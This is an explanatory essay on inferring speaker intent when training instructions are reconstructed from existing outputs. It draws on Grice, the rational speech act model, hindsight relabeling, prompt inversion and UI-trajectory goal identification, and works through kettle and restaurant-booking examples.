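# Recovering speaker intent when instructions are reconstructed from outputs

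## Literal meaning, speaker meaning and the rational speech act model

A reconstructed instruction is one written to fit an output that already exists. Suppose a website has a paragraph of about 120 words on how to clean a kettle by half filling it with equal parts white vinegar and water, boiling it, letting it stand for an hour and rinsing it twice. A language model reads the paragraph and writes this instruction: "Write one paragraph of about 120 words explaining how to descale a kettle with white vinegar and water, including the standing time and the number of rinses." The paragraph meets every requirement in the instruction, but someone with limescale in their kettle would more likely type "how do I get limescale out of my kettle" and leave the vinegar, the length and the number of rinses to whoever answers.

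Developers make training data in this backward order because outputs are plentiful and instructions are not. To learn to follow instructions, a model needs many examples of an instruction paired with a good response, and people write good responses slowly. The web already holds many finished texts. There are also many logs of people clicking through websites and recordings of robots moving their arms, mostly with no instruction attached. A language model can write the missing sentence or two for each output in seconds. But the trained system will later receive instructions from people who chose their words without an output in front of them.

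An instruction of this kind can go right or wrong in three separate respects: fulfilment, wording and intent. Fulfilment means that the output satisfies the instruction. The wording is right if someone who wanted this result would have put it this way. Intent is the result a person wants, including whatever they leave unsaid, and an instruction gets it right if somebody wanted what the output delivers. The long kettle instruction is fulfilled and has a believable intent behind it, but its wording is unnatural. People do say and mean "How do I descale a kettle without vinegar, I can't stand the smell", but the paragraph doesn't fulfil it. If a program clicking at random on a website happens to switch the language to Norwegian and back, the clicks fulfil "switch the site to Norwegian, then back to English", and the wording is ordinary English, but nobody wanted it done.

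### What words mean and what a speaker means

Philosophers of language have long studied the gap between an instruction's words and a person's intent, usually starting with Paul Grice. His *Meaning* (1957) begins with two uses of the verb "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when it is half empty, because the conductor can make a mistake. The rings mean what they do because somebody means something by them. For cases like the bell, Grice proposed roughly that a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect.

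Grice also applied the idea to commands. Someone who wants a miser to leave a room could throw a pound note out of the window. The miser leaves as planned, but throwing the note did not mean "leave", because it works whether or not he sees its purpose. Pointing at the door does mean "leave". Similarly, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but only the wave depends on the driver understanding what the policeman wants.

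On this account, a reconstructed instruction has no speaker whose meaning one could check, because nobody uttered the kettle instruction to get the kettle paragraph, which already existed. One can only ask what a person who wanted the paragraph would have said. Grice also defined speaker meaning more narrowly than intent. If a speaker intends an utterance to have one effect, and intends that effect to lead to another without relying further on the audience's recognition of her intention, only the first effect is part of what she meant. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle means to get an explanation. She also wants a clean kettle, and a good answer serves that wish, but it is not part of what she meant in Grice's sense.

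Grice thought that listeners assume by default that speakers intend what their words normally convey. If that leaves doubt, they consider the setting and any purpose the speaker obviously has. For example, when a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, listeners can tell that he does not want a bicycle pump.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, examined in more depth how people convey more than they say. In one example, A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. In the last part, B *said* only that the friend has not been to prison, but may have *implicated*, a verb Grice introduced, that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation. The listener infers this by assuming that B is cooperating, which for Grice means contributing what the accepted purpose of the conversation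 requires at that point.

Grice described cooperation through maxims grouped under quantity, quality, relation and manner. Quantity and relation matter most for instructions. Under quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant." Both also apply outside conversation. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects to be handed four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later.

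Grice had doubts about the "no more" half of quantity, since too much information might only waste time. But he noted that it can also mislead, because hearers may suppose that the excess has a point. In the kettle example, a person who reads a request for "about 120 words" and "the number of rinses" will start to wonder why those details matter, and perhaps whether the text is for the back of a packet. In fact, they are there only because the finished paragraph happened to have them. Grice also said that he had written the maxims as though talk were only for exchanging information, and that the scheme needed widening to cover talk that influences or directs what other people do, as instructions do.

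### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turns much of Grice's prose account into arithmetic. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model as a stack of three imagined people, each of whom (except the one at the bottom) reasons about the person below. Here *u* is an utterance and *w* is what the speaker wants to convey. In a simple game, *w* is an object she is pointing out with a word, and for an instruction, *w* is her intent.

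At the bottom is the literal listener, L0, who knows what words mean and nothing about why people choose them:

L0(w | u) ∝ P0(w) × ⟦u⟧(w)

L0(w | u) is the probability that this listener gives to *w* after hearing *u*. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if *u* is true of *w* and 0 if it is false. P0(w) is the probability the listener gives to *w* before hearing *u*, and is usually the same for every *w*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side for each *w* by the total over all *w* gives probabilities that add up to 1.

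Above L0 is the speaker, S1, who picks words by imagining how L0 would take them:

S1(u | w) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(w | u) − cost(u)))

This is the probability that a speaker who wants to convey *w* chooses *u*. An utterance scores higher the more likely it is to lead L0 to *w*, and lower the greater its cost(u), the effort of saying it, which might grow with its length. The number α (alpha) sets how strongly she favors the highest-scoring utterance. When α is 0, she picks at random among the true utterances, and as α grows, she increasingly favors the single best. She never says anything false, because L0 would then give *w* a probability of 0, the logarithm of which is minus infinity, and the exponential of that is 0.

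If L0 starts with equal probabilities, the rule for a true utterance reduces to (1/n)^α × exp(−α × cost(u)), where n is the number of things that *u* is true of. Scontras and colleagues match Grice's maxims to parts of this rule: quality is the requirement that *u* be true, quantity is the preference for a small n, and part of manner is the preference for low cost.

At the top sits the pragmatic listener, L1, who infers intent by asking why the speaker chose these words over others:

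L1(w | u) ∝ P(w) × S1(u | w)

Here P(w) is how likely L1 thought *w* was before hearing anything. The rule is Bayes' theorem, with the speaker's choice of words as the evidence. In the case of instructions, P is the prior over intents, or how common each intent is before anyone sees an output, and S1 is the speaker model, the probability that a person with a given intent would choose a given wording. The kettle question is about the speaker model. (Working back from an output to an instruction takes more than L1, since the wording is then among the unknowns.)

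The standard illustration has three objects on a table: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say one word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Set α to 1, ignore cost and treat the objects as equally likely. On hearing "blue", L0 gives 1/2 to each of the two blue objects. "Square" also leaves two candidates, while "circle" and "green" leave one each. A speaker who wants the blue square has two equally good words, so she says each half the time. For the blue circle, "circle" would bring L0 to the right object with certainty and "blue" only half the time, so "circle" gets twice the weight. The speaker's probabilities come out like this:

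| Speaker wants | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

L1 hears "blue" and reads down that column, which gives 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4. The speaker probably means the square, because she had a better word for the circle and didn't use it.

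This preference is mild and easy to change. Raising α to 4 increases the square's share to about 0.89, while making the circle one and a half times as likely as the square beforehand gives each object 0.5. Removing the word "circle" reverses the preference, even though the objects and the word L1 heard stay the same, because it changes what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who wants the blue circle can now only say "blue", whereas one who wants the blue square still says it half the time, so L1 favors the circle by 2/3 to 1/3.

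Relation is missing from the bare model. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) shows how researchers usually add it, by treating relevance as informativeness about the question at issue. In its example, there are four cookies on a plate, and someone reports that Alex ate some of them. "Some" is literally true if Alex ate all four, but a speaker who knew that would say "all" four times as often as "some" (with α at 1 again). If every number from none to four was equally likely beforehand, L0 gives "all four" a probability of 0.25 after hearing "some", while L1 gives it only about 0.06. This difference is an effect of quantity. If the speaker and listener were only discussing whether Alex ate *any* cookies, "some" and "all" would answer the question equally well. The speaker would then have less reason to choose "all", and L1 would give a higher probability to Alex having eaten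 all four.

This also applies to instructions. A person who cares only about getting the limescale off has no reason to mention a word count, so a listener can infer very little about her preferred length when she doesn't give one. But it would be strange for someone filling a fixed space on a label not to mention length.

### How well the model fits people

Frank and Goodman tested the model with games like the one above. *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) reports that 745 people in the United States took part online. Each person completed one trial, which showed three objects and asked for bets that added up to 100. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another group learned that a speaker had used a word they did not know, and bet on which object it referred to. Their bets served as P(w),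 a measure of how much each object stood out. The third group heard a real word such as "blue" and bet on the object. The experimenters fixed α at 1 and gave all words the same cost, which left little room to tune the model to the answers.

Predictions correlated with the average bets at r = 0.98 for speakers and r = 0.99 for listeners, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Some of this fit comes from easy cases, since nobody bets on the green square after hearing "blue". Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the listener correlation was 0.87.

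In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) asked how well a simpler listener would have done, which the original paper had not examined. This listener knows what the words mean and which objects stand out, but does not reason about the speaker. They found that in about a third of the 2012 items the word alone picked out one object, and in about 40 percent no amount of reasoning could determine which object was meant. Only around 17 percent were like the "blue" example, where reasoning about the speaker favours a single object.

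They then ran the game again with 3,374 people and a wider range of scenes, using boots, mitts, fish and tables in place of circles and squares. The simpler listener model matched people's choices slightly better than the rational speech act model did (r = 0.89 against 0.87). Excluding predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. In the scenes that matter most, with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, listeners who heard "blue" were guessing, splitting 49 to 51 between the boot and the mitt.

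A second experiment, with 1,440 new participants, gave somewhat less clear results. With that experiment's own salience ratings, the equations above predict that 64 percent of listeners who hear "blue" will choose the blue boot, as will 60 percent of those who hear "boot". The observed figures were 64 percent and 45 percent, so the prediction was accurate for "blue" but much too high for "boot". The model does not explain why listeners would treat the two words differently.

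In the first of these experiments, the model predicted speakers' choices well (r = 0.93), though people were, if anything, more informative than it predicts. When the target was the blue mitt, 94 percent said "mitt", and when it was the green boot, 90 percent said "green"; with α at 1, the model predicts 67 percent in both cases. Speakers also showed a preference for nouns that informativeness can't explain. For the blue boot, where "blue" and "boot" are equally informative, 68 percent said "boot". A listener who knew these habits and had no favourite among the objects would have put about 85 percent on the blue boot after hearing either word, but for actual listeners the figure was around half.

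This split is rather encouraging for reconstructed instructions. Whether a person who wanted this paragraph would have given that instruction is a question about speakers, and the speaker half of the model has good evidence behind it. The split is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to test an instruction by showing it to people and asking what its author wanted, because that is the listener's task. One shouldn't rely too heavily on the listener result, though, because the participants had little reason to think hard about a stranger's choice of words. They earned 33 cents, saw one scene, and spent a median of 12 seconds on the key question.

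Other criticisms concern what the modeller has to specify by hand. Scontras and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent way to set α, so researchers generally fit it to the data they are trying to explain. The list of alternative utterances is a bigger problem, because removing one word can reverse the inference. Degen says the framework "simply is not a theory of alternatives", but she counts this as a strength because researchers can try different lists and see which one fits people's behaviour. That works when there is behaviour to compare with, but a developer who has only the kettle paragraph cannot tell which other requests its imaginary reader considered and rejected.

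The model also seems to give prior beliefs too much weight. If everyone knows that Alex always clears the plate, the model predicts that a listener who hears "some" will still think Alex probably ate everything. Early evidence, which Degen reviews, suggests that prior beliefs influence people less than this. One repair lets a listener who hears a surprising utterance suspect that the situation is abnormal (perhaps Alex is on a diet) and set her usual expectations aside. Such a listener might well react to the kettle instruction's standing time and rinse count by imagining an unusual customer. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), who built an artificial learner on the model, warn in *How to talk so AI will learn* that a listener who is wrong about the speaker will draw the wrong inferences.

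The rational speech act model is also hard to scale. Most applications cover only a handful of meanings and utterances, with the literal meaning of each utterance written out in advance, and exact Bayesian inference becomes unmanageable as these lists grow. Researchers have begun to get round this by using neural language models to generate the candidate wordings, for tasks such as image captioning and spatial instructions. Whether a wording such as "how do I get limescale out of my kettle" is on the list then depends on what the language model tends to write.

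## One restaurant booking and the instructions that fit it

A booking agent has reserved a table at Umi, a sushi restaurant, and the log records the booking but not the request. The town has 20 restaurants, 4 of which serve sushi. The person might have wanted only Umi, any sushi restaurant, or any restaurant at all. We consider only people whose request a table at Umi would satisfy, and assume that 10 percent of them want Umi, 30 percent want sushi and 60 percent would take any of the 20. These shares are the prior over intents. We also assume at first that everyone says exactly what they want, so guessing the request is the same as guessing the intent.

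Checking which candidate requests the booking fulfils does not narrow them down, because it fulfils all of them. The shares therefore stay at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the best guess is still that the person would have eaten anywhere.

That wastes evidence, because a table at Umi is much less surprising after some requests than after others. How much less depends on the executor, meaning whoever or whatever turns an instruction into an output (here, the agent). Suppose it picks evenly among the options that a request permits. Asked for Umi, it books Umi every time. Asked for sushi, it books Umi one time in four, and asked for any restaurant, one time in twenty. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the corresponding chance and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 (apart from rounding):

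| Request | Prior | Chance of booking Umi | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umi only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.49 |
| any of 4 sushi places | 0.3 | 1/4 | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| any of 20 restaurants | 0.6 | 1/20 | 0.030 | 0.15 |

"Umi only" has gone from the least likely request to the most likely, but its probability is still slightly below one half. A developer who labels every such booking "Book a table at Umi" will be wrong about half the time, and every wrong label will pass a fulfilment check. Every wrong label will also describe a narrower wish than the person had, as the kettle instruction did with its 120 words.

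### Relabeling a run with the goal it reached

Writing a goal after the event is an established technique in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward is often all or nothing, so a program that never succeeds learns almost nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone learning hockey whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right. The method therefore stores each run (one recorded sequence of actions) with its original goal and again with a goal that the run did reach. In the simplest version, that second goal is the state in which the run ended.

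"Hindsight Experience Replay" treats a goal as a test that a state of the world either passes or fails, and assumes only that for any state it is easy to find a goal the state passes. Finding that goal amounts to working a fulfilment check backward. In the paper's simplest experiment, a program had to turn a row of bits into a target row by flipping one bit at a time, and it received a reward of −1 at every step until the rows matched. A standard learning algorithm could solve the task with up to 13 bits, and with up to 50 when it was also trained on the extra goals.

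Hindsight relabeling means replacing the instruction a run failed to carry out with one that it fulfils. In the hockey and bit-flipping cases, it doesn't matter that nobody wanted the new goal, because the program is only learning which actions lead to which outcomes. Andrychowicz and colleagues justify the swap by noting that a goal influences what the agent does but not how the world responds. But for anyone trying to infer intent, the goal's influence on the actions is the only evidence.

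Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, asked which task a run should get when several might suit it. They connected relabeling to inverse reinforcement learning, which observes behaviour and infers what reward the agent was pursuing. Their ideal agent produces runs with a probability that grows exponentially with reward. The best way to relabel old runs, in the sense of bringing the pairs of task and run as close as possible to what that agent would produce, is to draw each run's task from this distribution:

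q(task | run) ∝ p(task) × exp(reward − log Z(task))

Here p(task) is the prior, and the reward is the run's total on that task. Z(task) is the sum of exp(reward) over every possible run, weighted by how the environment responds to actions.

For the booking, borrow the reward that Eysenbach and colleagues use for reaching a goal, which is 0 for success and minus infinity for failure. The exponential of 0 is 1 and that of minus infinity is 0, so Z adds 1 for each restaurant that the request permits and nothing for the rest. It is 1 for Umi, 4 for sushi and 20 for anywhere. The formula then gives 0.1/1, 0.3/4 and 0.6/20, which are the products in the table. (This treats a booking as a single act. If a run is a series of clicks, Z counts the series, and a restaurant that the agent can reach by more routes gets more weight.)

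Hindsight experience replay is a special case. If every task is to reach one exact end state, only one task fits each run, so the posterior gives that task a probability of 1. The problem in the booking comes from requests that leave something open, as most do.

Without Z, the formula returns the prior, and "any restaurant" ranks first again. Eysenbach and colleagues warn more generally that assigning each run to the task on which it earned the most reward would often send most runs to the easiest task. They tested this on a simulated running robot, with a different target speed for each task, and added a constant bonus to the reward for one speed. The bonus made no difference when they relabeled the runs with Z. When they relabeled without Z, that speed got a disproportionate share of the runs, and the robot trained on those labels did much worse.

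Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different remedy for the same problem. They compare a run with earlier runs on each candidate task and choose the task on which it ranks highest. That works when rewards come in degrees, but the booking would rank at the top for all three requests, since no run can do better than fulfil a request. Their tie-breaker subtracts the score that the agent expects on each task. An agent that reliably books what people ask for would expect the maximum score on all three, so the tie would remain. The requests differ in how many bookings each one permits, but the tie-breaker only accounts for how hard each one is to fulfil.

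Eysenbach and colleagues sample a task from the posterior instead of choosing the most likely one. In the booking example, this would lower the share of correct labels from about 49 percent to about 39. But over many bookings, sampling would preserve the mix of broad and narrow requests, whereas always choosing "Umi only" would remove the broad ones from the training data.

The speaker in the rational speech act model also divides by a total, which is easy to confuse with Z. Z adds up what the executor could have done for a given request, while the speaker's total adds up what she could have said for a given intent. If four more sushi restaurants open in the town, the posterior for "Umi only" rises from 0.49 to 0.62, though nobody talks any differently. If the booking site adds a "surprise me" button, people who would eat anywhere get a new way to say so, but the number of tables they would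 accept stays the same.

### Adding the wording

The tasks in this work on relabeling are rewards, so there is no place in the formula for how a person would phrase one. Putting wording in takes one more factor. Keep *w* for the intent and *u* for the instruction, and write *y* for the output. If a person with an intent words an instruction, and an executor then acts on it, the probability of each pairing of intent and instruction, given the output, is:

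p(w, u | y) ∝ p(w) × S(u | w) × π(y | u)

The first two factors are the prior over intents and the speaker model. The last factor, π(y | u), is the probability that the executor produces *y* given those words.

So far S has been 1 for the sentence that states each intent exactly. Now suppose one in ten people who would eat anywhere say "Book Umi" anyway, because they remember Umi. Everything else stays the same.

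| Intent | Wording | p(w) | S(u given w) | π(y given u) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umi only | "Book Umi" | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.38 |
| any sushi place | "Book a sushi place" | 0.3 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.075 | 0.29 |
| any restaurant | "Book somewhere for dinner" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/20 | 0.027 | 0.10 |
| any restaurant | "Book Umi" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.23 |

A small habit of speech among a large group of people has made "Book Umi" a better guess at the wording, with a probability of 0.61 when its two rows are added together. But it has also lowered the probability that the person wanted only Umi from 0.49 to 0.38.

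Suppose next that the request turns up in another log, and it was "Book Umi". Does the booking still help to show what the person wanted? By the formula,

p(w | u, y) = p(w) S(u | w) π(y | u) / Σ p(w′) S(u | w′) π(y | u)

where the sum runs over every possible intent *w′*. The executor's term π(y | u) does not contain the intent, so it is the same in every part of the sum and cancels:

p(w | u, y) = p(w) S(u | w) / Σ p(w′) S(u | w′) = p(w | u)

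Once the instruction *u* is known, the output *y* adds nothing about the intent *w*, so the pragmatic listener infers *w* from the words alone. For "Book Umi", the probability that the person wanted only Umi is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.06), or about 0.63, whether or not anyone looks at what the agent booked. When the original instruction is lost, the output is evidence about the intent only through what it reveals about the instruction, so even a perfect reconstruction gives the reader no more information about the intent than the original sentence would have.

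The result depends on the agent having seen only the instruction *u*. If the agent also knew that this customer had eaten at Umi every Friday for a year, asked her a question before booking, or was corrected by her as she watched, its choice could depend on her intent through something other than *u*. A log that leaves out cancelled bookings has a similar problem, because whether people cancel depends on what they wanted.

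It is different again when the person made the output herself. If she did the booking on the website, there was no instruction, and the clicks depend directly on *w*. Someone set on Umi would probably type its name into the search box, while someone who felt like sushi might filter by cuisine and open four menus before settling on the same table. In that case the formula becomes

p(w, u | y) ∝ p(w) × H(y | w) × S(u | w)

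where H(y | w) is the probability that a person with that intent would act this way, and *u* is a sentence she never said but might have. Her clicks can now carry more information about her intent than any short request would. Two people who would both have typed "book Umi" may browse quite differently. A writer's own paragraph about descaling kettles also belongs here, with the complication that the person who wrote it and the person who needs it are usually not the same.

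### How each part of the guess can fail

An error in any one of the three factors can spoil the inference, even if the instruction fits the output perfectly.

The prior should describe the people who will use the system. If the shares in the booking example were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the posterior for "Umi only" would be 0.76 instead of 0.49, even with the same agent and the same booking. When a language model writes the missing request, its prior over what people commonly ask for comes from its training text, which may poorly represent diners in this town.

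*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without a prior. The researchers took answers from a collection of short factual questions and searched for prompts that would lead a small language model to each answer. When the search only maximized the probability of the answer, it often found near-gibberish that worked better than the real question. Their method instead samples prompts in proportion to the probability of the answer given the prompt, times the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. Of the methods compared, it produced the most natural questions, and the answers were only slightly less probable than after the real questions. The search procedure mattered as well, since an older search method still produced gibberish when it penalized unnatural text but started from random tokens (words or pieces of words).

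Their prior, however, is over wordings rather than intents. In the notation used here it is p(u), the sum of p(w)S(u | w) over intents w, which combines how common each intent is with how people phrase it. A model with a good p(u) can write requests that look normal and still infer the wrong intents behind them.

The speaker model can fail independently of the other factors, as it does for people who say "Book Umi" out of habit. It is also the hardest factor to check from a log of outputs, because the log doesn't include the wording of the instructions.

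An executor is rarely as even-handed as the one in the example. Suppose the agent always takes the first restaurant on the list, and Umi comes first under both "sushi" and "all restaurants". It then books Umi after any of the three requests, so the likelihoods are all 1 and the posterior equals the prior of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If Umi is at the bottom of both lists, the same agent books it only when someone asks for it by name, so the request must have been for Umi. Changing one assumption about the software therefore raises the probability that the person asked for Umi by name from 10 percent to 100 percent. Executors also make mistakes. The person may have asked for the noodle bar next door and been booked into Umi by error, in which case a fulfilment check would have ruled out the true request at the start.

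### Recovering the wording of a prompt from a model's output

When a language model carries out an instruction, researchers can measure how much of the instruction can be recovered from the output. The model receives a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets out the task of recovering a hidden prompt from what the model produces. The results depend mostly on how much of the model's process one can see.

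*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from those states. But a finished text contains only the tokens the model picked, and many prompts can produce the same text.

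Next-token probabilities lie in between. From the probabilities for a single next token, Morris and colleagues recovered 27 percent of prompts to the model Llama 2 word for word, and 23 percent for its chat version. From sampled text they recovered none for the chat version. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, improved on this by training a model to guess the prompt from several sampled replies. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, then used probabilities from many steps of a reply, and compared their method with the text-only one on prompts to Llama 2 Chat. The share that each method recovered exactly was:

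| Prompts | Next-token probabilities | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| general instructions, same collection as the training data | 51.1% | 21.1% |
| requests for code | 60.5% | 16.9% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 13.0% | 1.2% |

The drop in the last row may be partly because chat training teaches models to refuse some of these requests, and refusals look much alike. Nazir and colleagues also found that base models, which have not had chat training, tend to repeat their prompts verbatim, which makes these models easier to invert.

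The gap is even wider in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025), which assumed access to the model's weights and searched for the input directly. When a very small model was given random strings of up to ten tokens, the search recovered 79.5 percent of them exactly from the full set of probabilities for one output token, but 3.6 percent from 25 tokens of output text. For strings of up to three tokens and an output of 100 tokens, it recovered 16.7 percent from the text alone and 69 percent from the text plus the model's top score at each step. On realistic messages of 15 to 24 tokens, however, it recovered none exactly.

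The newest text-only result is from July 2026. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict each previous token from the ones after it, so that it could start from a reply and work back through the prompt. On 100 prompts to a small chat model, it scored 64.8 for exact match, against 25.4 for the best version of the earlier text-only method. These scores can't be percentages of prompts recovered word for word, because each such prompt would score 100 for token overlap. The average overlap would then be at least 64.8, but it was 63.6. The scores probably measure how many tokens were right, so they show clear progress on text-only recovery but can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

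Suhail and colleagues also sampled several prompts for the same reply, which shows the ambiguity more clearly. One reply gave steps for learning about competitors' prices. The backward model produced the original question, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", but also a question about attracting clients and a request for a list of pricing strategies. When they fed reconstructed prompts back to the chat model, the replies were generally more alike than the prompts were. Choosing the right prompt is hard even from a short list. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, showed language models one of their own replies with several paraphrases of a question, and asked which one had produced it. The models were right between 36 and 61 percent of the time, even though the experimenters had chosen questions whose paraphrases led to noticeably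 different replies.

Even if these methods could recover every prompt word for word from its reply, some intent would stay unknown. For the booking, we would know only that the person said "Book Umi", which leaves a 37 percent chance that she would have been happy anywhere. The question about competitors' prices could come from a shopkeeper setting her own prices or a student with an essay due, and they would want different things from the answer. Inversion also requires a prompt to recover, and the paragraph about the kettle never had one. The clearest case of wording without intent is Skapars and colleagues' random strings, which nobody had meant anything by and most of which their method recovered exactly.

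## Inferring a person's task from taps and clicks

Measuring how well anyone can recover a task from an output requires outputs whose tasks are known. Developers of web and phone agents already have datasets that pair a written task with a run in which a person carried it out, stored as screenshots with each click, tap or typed word marked. Agents learn to produce the run from the task. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) reversed this by showing people and models the run and asking them to write the task.

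Berkovitch and colleagues at Google Research used two datasets, one of tasks done on websites and one of tasks done on phones. For the website dataset, Mind2Web, annotators invented tasks for popular websites, with suggestions from a GPT model to start them off, and recorded themselves doing them. One task was to find experiences in London that last no more than an hour and have at least four stars. The phone dataset, Android in the Zoo, is a smaller selection from Android in the Wild with fewer errors and repeats. For Android in the Wild, annotators carried out instructions on emulated phones. The instructions came from crowd workers, the dataset's creators, language models and technical documentation.

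They recognized that one run can fit several tasks, and gave the example of a sushi booking much like the one at Umi. For them, a good answer is the most likely task given the tasks in the dataset, so the dataset supplies the prior over intents.

### When two descriptions count as the same task

A run fulfils a task to change something, such as buying an item or adjusting a setting, if it completes what the task requires. It fulfils a task to find information if it brings up that information, even if the same page shows other facts.

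Berkovitch and colleagues then compare two tasks by which runs would fulfil them. Task A *satisfies* task B if every reasonable run that fulfils A would also fulfil B. "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", but the second doesn't satisfy the first, because a person can buy a ticket for a later train. Two tasks *match* if each satisfies the other, and *partially match* if only one does.

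Whether two tasks match depends on the setting. "Find a large dining table" matches "Find a dining table for 10-12 people" on a website that classes tables of that size as large. "Every reasonable run" also includes runs on other days, when prices and stock may differ. So "buy the cheapest flight" does not satisfy "book a flight for under $500", even if the cheapest flight to London costs $450 today, because next week the cheapest may cost more than $500.

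The instructions to annotators departed from the definition in one respect. Annotators were told that "Reserve a Chevrolet Colorado truck" and "Reserve a truck" generally don't satisfy each other, although by the logic of the train ticket example the first should satisfy the second. This could move some cases from partial match to no match, but it can't create or remove a match, so the match rates are safer to rely on.

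Annotators also ignored differences in wording, so a match doesn't show whether a person would have phrased the request that way. The guidelines for the people who wrote descriptions also steered them away from ordinary speech. They had to write commands, never questions, and for websites they had to give full dates, so "a table for next week" became "a table for 1.6.2024".

### How often people and models found the task

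Two language-processing specialists who did not know the datasets each wrote tasks for 50 web runs and 50 phone runs. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same, and annotators judged 100 descriptions per model from each dataset. Before this, three of the researchers had checked how consistently they made such judgments. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect), was between 0.77 and 0.91. The results were:

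| Runs | Writer | Run fulfils description | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web | people | all | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| web | GPT-4 | 86% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| web | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| phone | people | all | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| phone | GPT-4 | 78% | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| phone | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 57% | 26% | 17% |

A run fulfils its recorded task, so it also fulfils any description that matches that task. Subtracting the match rate from the fulfilment rate gives the share of descriptions that fit the run but did not match the task. For GPT-4 on websites, this share is 42 percent, almost as large as the share it got right. For Gemini, it is 29 percent on websites and 31 percent on phones. A developer who kept every description that passed a fulfilment check would have kept all of these. The runs fulfilled every human description, so the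 check would have rejected none of them, although a fifth to a quarter did not match the recorded task.

The model scores are out of date, since both models are from the spring of 2024. The comparison also slightly favored the people, who were told to give the most likely goal and reminded that users did not know a website's content in advance. The models were told to give all pertinent details and got no such reminder.

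The human scores have remained useful for longer. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) suggest treating 80 and 76 percent as a practical upper bound for the task. They describe these figures as how often people's descriptions matched each other, but the figures measure how often the descriptions matched the recorded tasks. The two people's descriptions matched each other on 81 percent of the web runs and 94 percent of the phone runs.

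On phones, when one reader described the task wrongly, the other usually made the same mistake. Someone with only the runs would have seen two careful readers agree 94 percent of the time, with no sign that about a quarter of their descriptions were wrong. Checking a reconstructed instruction against one written by a second person or model can therefore miss errors that both make.

It is less clear that nobody could beat 80 percent. With only 50 runs per dataset, the figure could easily be several points too high or too low. A model trained on many Mind2Web tasks could also learn which details the annotators liked to include, and so outperform a person who had never seen the dataset. What it learned about those annotators might be little help in inferring anyone else's task.

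### Too narrow, too broad, or invisible

Gemini's descriptions tended to be more specific than the recorded tasks. For one shopping run, it copied a headset's full product name, including its colors and the consoles it works with. Both models sometimes included details the person could hardly have known beforehand. If the task was to read recent news about Apple stock, for example, a model might name the article the person opened. Like the 120-word length of the kettle paragraph, the title accurately records what happened, but the person only came across it while carrying out the task.

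Developers still push models toward specific labels. *TeleTune* (2026), which presents a method for improving agents' skills from logs, prompts a model to give the "most specific plausible user goal" behind a successful Mind2Web run. The model must keep every product, date, filter and sort order it can recover, on the grounds that a click on one of these may express something the user wanted. It often does, and the approach may suit Mind2Web, whose tasks contain an average of 4.4 separate facts by Cohen and colleagues' count. But it will also give labels as narrow as "Book a table at Umi" for people who left the choice of restaurant open.

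GPT-4 more often made the opposite error, describing the steps a person took instead of their purpose. 12 percent of its web descriptions began with "Navigate". For some phone runs in which the person was shopping, it gave the task as logging into an account or declining an insurance offer, which the person had only done along the way.

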